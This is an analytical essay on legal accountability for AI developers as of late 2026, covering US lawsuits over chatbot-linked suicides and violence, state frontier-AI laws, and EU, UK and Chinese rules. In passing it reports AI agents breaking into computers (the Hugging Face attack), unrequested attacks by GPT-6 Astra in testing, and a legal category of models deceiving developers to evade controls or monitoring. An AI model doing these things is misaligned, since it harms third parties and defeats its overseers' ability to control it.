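Most accountability for injuries in the United States comes from state tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The federal repeals of 2025 left tort law in place. Judges develop much of it case by case, so a family can sue over a chatbot even if their state has no statute on chatbots.

By early December 2026, families and state officials had filed dozens of suits against AI developers. The leading cases had produced settlements and some early rulings, but no verdict.

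A claimant generally has to prove four things. The developer must have owed a duty to take care. It must have broken that duty or, under strict product liability, supplied a defective product. The carelessness or defect must have caused the harm, and the harm must be a kind the law compensates.

### Whether the developer owed a duty

A federal court in Florida considered most of these steps in a suit by Megan Garcia. Her son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing services.

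In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win, so the ruling didn't establish what had happened.

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. The court found that Garcia had cited no authority for basing such a relationship on the company's control of its app. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the app was dangerous when they released it, and the court held that this was enough to allege a duty.

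A frontier developer would find it hard to avoid that rule because its own system cards describe dangers it foresees. Courts in other states may apply narrower rules.

Duty is also harder to establish when a user harms someone else. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

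The outcome could affect more than shooting cases. Someone who used a model to grow a pathogen or shut down a hospital would also be a criminal acting on their own decision, so if courts accept OpenAI's argument, the victims of such an attack would have a much weaker claim, no matter how little the developer had tested the model.

### Whether a chatbot is a product and its output is speech

Strict liability for defects applies only to products, and courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. They have split over whether social media platforms are products. The Florida court treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages and its chatbots' human mannerisms. Claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations would not qualify.

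This distinction affects some dangerous failures more than others. When an agent breaks into a company's computers, the harm comes from what the software does, which looks like an ordinary product defect. But if a model explains how to make a weapon, the information causes the harm. The victims would have to base their claim on a design choice, such as a missing filter, and the developer would reply that they were really complaining about the model's words.

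The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. The court agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But it said it was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. It drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in a 2024 Supreme Court case about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI model.

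FIRE, a free-speech group, criticised this as "only a cursory analysis" on its case page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism is partly fair, because people read a chatbot's answers for their meaning and the court itself recognised that listeners have First Amendment rights. But the court left the question open for later in the case.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide before anyone had answered the question it raised. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available.

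Other courts can follow the 2025 ruling, but they don't have to. OpenAI is still arguing in the Florida State University cases that ChatGPT isn't a product. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants "false hope" about the long run. But a developer still has to take the cost of a settlement into account, even if it believes it would have won the case.

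### Short testing as part of the claim

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They say ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

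The Raines allege in their suit that Altman brought forward the 2024 launch of the GPT-4o model to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

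These are allegations, and OpenAI is contesting the cases. Even if the allegations are true, they provide little evidence about the effects of deregulation, because Biden's reporting requirement was in force throughout 2024.

Under strict liability, the claimants must show that the design was defective. Short testing mainly helps explain why OpenAI missed or ignored the defect. Under California law, though, once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

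Testing a model too briefly can itself be negligent. But the claimants have to show what a careful developer would have done, in an industry with few settled practices. They also have to show that the missing tests would have found the problem. If OpenAI had spent another two months testing only whether the model would help with weapons, it might have learned nothing about how the model treated a distressed teenager over months of conversation.

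OpenAI holds most of the evidence on these points. Claimants can demand it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A defendant that wins an early dismissal may avoid most of discovery, and a settlement can also keep test records private.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Coordination lets claimants share the cost of experts and of reviewing the same records. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the claimants' litigation, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court still had to decide whether OpenAI's testing fell short.

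### How internal research can count against a company

The claims against Google in the Garcia case show how a company's own research can expose it to liability by providing evidence of what it knew. Garcia accused Google of aiding Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Under Florida law, that claim requires Google to have actually known of the wrongdoing, not just carelessly failed to know.

The plaintiff pointed to internal Google reports and employees' research on the dangers of LaMDA, a chatbot model that Character Technologies' two founders had worked on at Google. According to her complaint, Google had refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. The court held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. A company that had never studied such models would have been harder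 to sue on this ground.

A developer's knowledge of risks also mattered in a federal ruling of 13 April 2026. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because his mother's estate had already sued in a California court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, as Legal Newsline reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. According to the Daily Journal, he explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that the risk of a user harming others may differ from the risk of self-harm.

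A developer that tests for one of these dangers therefore doesn't necessarily know about the other, which adds to the incentive not to test.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

Even with good records, a claimant has to show that the model's behaviour helped cause the injury. Someone who dies by suicide may have had other troubles, and a defendant can argue that these, or the person's own decision, caused the death. In the Garcia case, the court provisionally accepted that the app's design had made the harmful conversations possible. A jury would have had to decide how much those conversations contributed to the death.

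Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model before the trial. An expert who runs the current version a thousand times may therefore never reproduce what the user saw.

Chat logs solve part of this problem because they show what the model wrote. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge kept his account blocked and told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The claimant may still need training and test records to explain why the model wrote what it did, or to show that a different design would have behaved better. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer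 may have no log.

Several companies may also have contributed to the harm, such as one that trained the model, another that built an app on it, and a third that provided the computing power. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the company substantially participated in building it into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI, which couldn't have existed without Google's cloud services. The court found these allegations sufficient, but added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public.

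That reasoning could help people sue a frontier developer over an app that another company built on its model, especially if the two companies worked closely together. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of customers has a better argument that it took no part in designing any one customer's app.

### Harm that the law compensates

Courts have long compensated death and physical injury. The suits against OpenAI now extend to medical advice. In one, a Florida pastor says ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Trout and colleagues note that the most severe AI incidents have progressed from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025.

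Compensation is less certain for purely financial losses, because negligence law often does not cover a loss that involves no injury or property damage. A business that loses a week's sales because an AI agent disabled its supplier's computers might therefore recover nothing from the developer. Customers' contracts may also limit what they can claim.

Tort law also doesn't cover dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. If a developer releases a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen and nobody uses it that way, the developer owes nothing, even if it was extremely careless, because there is no one to compensate.

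### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, so someone defamed in a social media post usually has to sue the person who wrote it. In January 2024, when a radio host was suing OpenAI for defamation, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) wrote that how the law applies to generative AI was unsettled. OpenAI won that case in 2025, but the question is still open.

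The wording of the law favours claimants. Protection covers information from "another" provider, and a provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A developer whose model composes a new answer seems to be at least partly responsible for it. The developer could reply that the model only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's request. That argument is more convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it invents a medication schedule.

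Claimants also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of a service rather than its content. California courts have let some of these claims proceed against social media companies. In March 2026, verdicts in California and New Mexico found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Chatbot developers have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than those companies because their own models write the messages.

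Section 230's protection fits AI agents even less well than chatbots, because a company whose agent breaks into a server isn't publishing someone else's information. But if courts did apply Section 230 broadly to chatbots, they could dismiss many cases before discovery, and those claimants would never see how the developer had tested its model.

### What the loss of federal duties changes in a lawsuit

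In many states, a defendant that broke a safety law is automatically negligent if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a rule called negligence per se. If federal law had required testing, claimants could have relied on this rule, and would only have had to show that the developer skipped a required test and that this led to the injury.

The repeal of Biden's executive order on AI took little from people who sue developers for harm. The order required reports rather than tests, concerned national security, and stated that it created no rights that private people could enforce in court.

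Without a law on AI testing, claimants rely on laws written for other purposes. Garcia used a Florida law against sexual exploitation of children online, and the court let that claim proceed. Four of the eight cases in the motion to coordinate the California litigation included negligence per se claims (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence by planning how she should reduce her medication (Field, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, 2026). No comparable law covers a developer's failure to test whether its agent stays within its task.

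Claimants also lost a possible source of evidence, since they could have asked a developer for its copies of the red-team results it sent to the government. These results would have been useful in a case about hacking or biological weapons, but of little use to the Raines, because self-harm wasn't among the dangers the order listed.

Deregulation leaves developers freer before release, but it also gives them less protection in court. A company that meets a government safety standard can normally use this as evidence that it took reasonable care, and some states presume that such a company wasn't at fault. Congress can go further and make compliance a complete defence. Without a federal testing standard, a careful developer has to persuade each jury that its own choice of tests was good enough.

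### How the White House Accord could count in court

Voluntary commitments may partly fill this gap. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that people may come to see them as an industry's prevailing standard, which courts can consider when deciding what reasonable care required. The Accord says that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt its controls, so claimants could cite it against companies that never signed.

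Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent damages a hospital's systems during a test, and the agent's developer has no external auditor. The hospital could point out that six leading companies had agreed that frontier developers need one. If the developer was one of the six, the hospital could add that the company had promised to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. This might persuade a jury, but the hospital would still have to show that an auditor would probably have prevented the damage.

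The developer could answer that a political pledge isn't a legal standard. If it had an auditor, it could cite the same pledge in its defence, even if the auditor had checked only whether weak controls worked as designed.

Courts can require more care than an industry's own standard does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them. The judge reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A claimant could make the same argument about a cheap, effective test that developers don't yet run, but it would be harder to make about an expensive test of uncertain value.

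Arnold & Porter notes that if a company ignores its own pledge, regulators or private claimants could treat this as a deceptive practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act against a publicly traded company if the broken pledge amounts to a material misrepresentation to investors. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping their pledges or by making vaguer ones.

### State lawsuits after the Hugging Face attack

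On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The suits also accuse it of releasing one model after another with too little safety testing, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

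The suits raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. If that count succeeds, a developer could face consequences for how it tests a model, even before offering it to anyone.

State officials can sue where private claimants would struggle. Consumer-protection laws generally let them seek penalties without proving that a false statement caused a particular person's injury. They can also demand documents, and nine states have more staff and money for this than most families.

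A developer that says less about safety is less exposed to suits over false safety claims, so these suits could discourage companies from publishing detailed test results. The effect is probably modest for accurate results, since a developer that publishes bad results along with good ones is less likely to mislead anyone. It is stronger for broad assurances such as "safe" and "reliable", which the public may be better off without.

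Families and state officials brought that week's suits. None of the 13 complaints that Bernard and Hendrix list came from Hugging Face or another organisation whose computers an agent had entered. These organisations may settle privately, or decide that a lawsuit would cost more than the damage. A company that depends on a developer's models may also not want to sue it.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the Super Intelligence Force

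The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide, but it has narrowed its use of that power over AI. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews. The agency had imposed the order on the theory that the tool helped people deceive shoppers. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, had dissented.

The Rytr order concerned fake reviews, not dangerous capabilities, but its cancellation fits Ferguson's view that the agency shouldn't pursue AI tools merely because someone might misuse them. That view leaves the agency little basis for acting against a developer whose model helps criminals. Cancelling an order also removes a threat of fines, because the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act but can fine it for breaking an order.

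However, the law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents in its 2026 investigation of leading developers. This could reveal test records that no private claimant has seen, although the FTC normally keeps such material confidential while it investigates.

Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, has gone further in public than the FTC. In October he said that developers are responsible if their products hack websites. MeriTalk reported that he also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer. He wanted the public to know that the government was requiring developers "to address any harms".

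Clayton's view is a reasonable reading of how tort law treats machines. A company can't usually avoid a claim by saying that its equipment acted unpredictably, and unpredictable behaviour may itself be evidence of a defect. But he gave this view in an interview, and courts decide who is liable. Baker Botts report that the Force he heads is still considering whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

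His statement may influence developers anyway, but informal pressure brings repairs and apologies more readily than compensation for victims.

### Which harms now have a real expected cost

The table compares the legal risk to developers from different harms as of early December 2026. The last column is an estimate based on these cases, because the settlement terms are private and no verdict has established how much a developer must pay.

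| Harm | Who could act | Main obstacle | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm by a young user | Family; state attorneys general | Proving causation | Real: several settlements and many pending suits |
| Injury after bad medical advice | Patient or family | Warnings and the user's own choices | Real but untested |
| False claims about safety or testing | State attorneys general; FTC | Showing that the claim was misleading | Real, but lower for a developer that says little |
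| Violent crime by a user | Victims and their families | Duty to people the user harms | Uncertain while the Florida State University cases continue |
| Break-in by a developer's own agent | The victim; state attorneys general | Tracing the agent; losses that are mainly financial | Uncertain: Iowa's suit may be an early test |
| Small losses spread over many people | Class actions; state attorneys general | Tracing, contract terms and legal costs | Low compared with the total harm |
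| Mass casualties from a weapon made with a model's help | Victims and their families | A criminal user, information as speech, and a developer unable to pay in full | Low compared with the harm |
| Dangerous capability that hasn't hurt anyone | No one in tort | No injury | None, unless the developer misled people about it |

Lawsuits over individual deaths can cost developers enough to affect how much they test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flaw in how a chatbot treats distressed users would lead to 25 suits, each with a 40% chance of costing the developer $10 million, for an expected total of $100 million. If another week of testing would prevent half of those deaths, it would save the developer an expected $50 million, which equals the weekly cost of delay in the earlier calculation. If the deaths would also damage the developer's reputation, the extra week of testing would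 cost less than skipping it.

That gives developers a reason to study long conversations with teenagers and other vulnerable users. It gives them much less reason to pay for specialists who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, because no court has yet made a developer pay for a similar harm. A developer may still test for that risk out of concern for the public or for its own survival.

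## Duties in US states, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

A developer that does not have to give test results to the US federal government may still have to give them to California or the European Commission. Both have binding rules on frontier models, and New York and Illinois will too from 1 January 2027. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary tests by a public institute. China checks chatbots before the public can use them, but mostly for different dangers.

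### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

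California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law doesn't prescribe any tests, so a company's duty to test is only as specific as its framework. If the framework promises a test for help with biological weapons, for example, the company is legally required to run it. The company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking this law.

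Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the day of its release, and a system card can serve as the report. Smaller developers need to give only basic product information, including the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part.

The law treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of giving access is to develop or evaluate the model. This definition would probably have covered Google's "preview" of Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the model's training crossed the threshold.

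Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow. It covers only:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
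- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which the law defines much as the FRONTIER Act does (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage);
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

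Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's sales. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

I suspect two other provisions will have more effect on the largest companies. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they may not punish employees who work on safety incidents for telling the attorney general about a serious danger. An employee who knows that a test in the framework never took place can therefore report it to the attorney general.

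### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of frontier AI laws, that lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections from the bill.

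New York's deadline is stricter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has happened, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. A company therefore can't extend the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private parties can't sue for a breach of the Act, but victims keep any claims they have under other laws.

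Large developers in California and New York must send officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, normally every three months. A developer in California may set another reasonable schedule by itself, but in New York the state office has to agree to it.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law requires a yearly independent audit of frontier developers, a requirement New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require one. The reporting deadlines are the same as New York's (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026), as are the maximum fines (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start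 a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, has the same rules on paying the auditor as the FRONTIER Act has for its yearly audit. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

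This is mainly a compliance audit, though the auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. A yearly audit may come too late for a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months in 2026, so an auditor arriving at the end of that year might have spent part of the visit on models that customers no longer used.

### California's market for auditors

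In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws meant to create a supply of auditors. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations, the kind of private checker that the FRONTIER Act would license. These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but California does not require any developer to hire one.

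A developer might do so anyway for protection in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a very weak safe harbour. A careful developer can show the audit to a jury, but victims can still argue that it missed the problem.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the law as the first of its kind and as California's response to a federal government "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. The law may not be the first, since LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) lists a Virginia bill on licensing such organisations as enacted in April.

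The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report misconduct. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, a year before California's registry must open.

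### How much of the federal gap the states fill

The state laws do more for the public than Biden's order did. The order required developers to send test results to the Commerce Department, whereas California requires large developers to publish a summary of theirs. The states' requirement that developers follow a framework is also close to a duty to test, which the federal government never imposed.

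State emergency offices don't test models, and no state has an equivalent of the NSA's classified benchmark. California may pass incident reports to the federal government but keeps them out of public records, so outsiders will see only anonymous yearly totals.

California may name a federal law, regulation or even guidance document as equivalent to its own rules on reporting incidents. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document, but once it has done so, it breaks state law if it doesn't comply. For example, if the Super Intelligence Force published voluntary guidance to report incidents within 72 hours and California named it as equivalent, the guidance would become binding under state law for every developer that had chosen to follow it.

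The number of models these laws cover is uncertain. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that only three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The true number is probably higher, because the list includes none of the leading models of 2026 and developers rarely disclose how much computation they use. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. These updates could bring in dangerous models trained with less computation, but the legislature would have to pass them.

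### Attempts to override the state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband funding, but then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

President Trump tried another route that December with an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The second argument is hard to make about frontier models because Congress has passed nothing that SB 53 could conflict with.

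The order led to a list of legislative recommendations, published in March 2026, in which the White House asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state laws. States continued to legislate despite the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it, and Illinois and California passed their 2026 laws. New York did soften its Act in the meantime. Federal pressure may have contributed, but industry had opposed the stricter version from the start.

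Congress could still end these state duties quickly. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. About fifteen more models fell between the two thresholds, according to the same Epoch estimates.

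A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it. Article 55 then sets four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The first of these is a duty to test, and it has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Act doesn't describe the tests, but a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 does. A company that signs the code can more easily show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, so it has to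 convince the Commission by other means.

Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. The model doesn't need the AI Office's approval. Signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see little of them. California gives the public stronger rights to this kind of information.

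The code also covers more kinds of harm than American state laws, which are limited to weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes without human oversight and loss of control. The code adds large-scale manipulation and requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights.

Its most disputed rule requires signatories to use outside testers unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or they can't find anyone qualified. CSIS reports that companies thought this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to lead the drafting, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". Both exceptions are open to abuse. The developer makes the initial judgement about whether its new model is similar to an old one, and new models tend to fail in ways that earlier ones didn't.

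For the first year, nobody could punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. At the hypothetical delay cost of $50 million a week used earlier, that is roughly the cost of delaying a release for three months of testing, while a state fine of $1 million is less than the cost of one day's delay.

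The Commission has begun with requests for information, the mildest of these powers, though it can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. A maximum fine deters developers more if they expect the Commission to impose it, and one round of requests is little evidence of whether it will.

### What the EU has postponed, dropped and added

The EU has also loosened some of its rules. In July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite the delay as a sign that the EU found its timetable unworkable. The delay did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models.

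The Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In negligence claims, the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. Claimants will now have to rely on each country's negligence law.

The new Product Liability Directive partly replaces it and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive imposes strict liability for defects and defines software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still debating whether software counts as a product.

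Claimants can prove their case more easily in three ways. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Claimants might argue that a breach of Article 55 qualifies, but no court has decided this. Finally, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage, can obtain a presumption on that point. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

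Developers gain much less from staying ignorant of defects under the directive than under negligence law. A developer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it cannot use this defence if a test that existed anywhere would have found the defect, even if it never ran that test.

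But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of personal data. A hospital that loses a week's income after an agent disables its computers cannot claim for that loss under the directive. The directive also does not address a developer's inability to pay for a catastrophe.

### The United Kingdom's tests by agreement

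Britain has no statute that makes a developer test a frontier model, report on it or wait before releasing it. It does have AISI, which is much better funded than CAISI and has a large technical staff. By late 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 leading models. It assesses whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons, how well they can hack, how strong their safeguards are, and whether they might escape human control.

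Developers decide what AISI may see and when. Some have given it versions of models without the usual safeguards, which allowed it to measure unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra in 2026. A developer that refused access would not be fined, though it would face embarrassment and might lose some of the government's goodwill.

AISI designs its own tests, so a reluctant developer can't choose easy ones. The institute depends on developers for access, though not for fees, and they might invite it to test less often if it published too many damaging results. It also can't stop a release.

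### China's security assessment and filing

Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies in China must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Regulators treat the filing as permission to launch, which makes China's system closer to licensing than the others in this section. Models that a company uses only for research or internally are exempt.

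A technical document of February 2024 shows what the assessment tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as undermining state power or national unity;
- discrimination;
- commercial violations, such as breaches of trade secrets;
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy;
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need particular care, such as medical advice.

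The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a second test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. In a third, it may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, including ones about Chinese politics and history. Assessors also sample the training data.

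The document asks companies to pay attention to long-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help with biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of them. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 follows the same general approach.

Chinese companies have launched hundreds of services under these rules, which is evidence that a government can make developers pass tests before release without stopping its AI industry. The rules are poor evidence of how burdensome it would be to test for dangerous failures, because finding out whether an agent will attack a power grid takes much longer than the days needed to ask a chatbot 1,000 questions.

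### The duties side by side

| | Who has duties | Before release | Deadline for incidents | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report; large developers follow their own framework and summarise test results | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Optional | $1 million per violation |
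| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | Much as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Optional | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | As in California | Much as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
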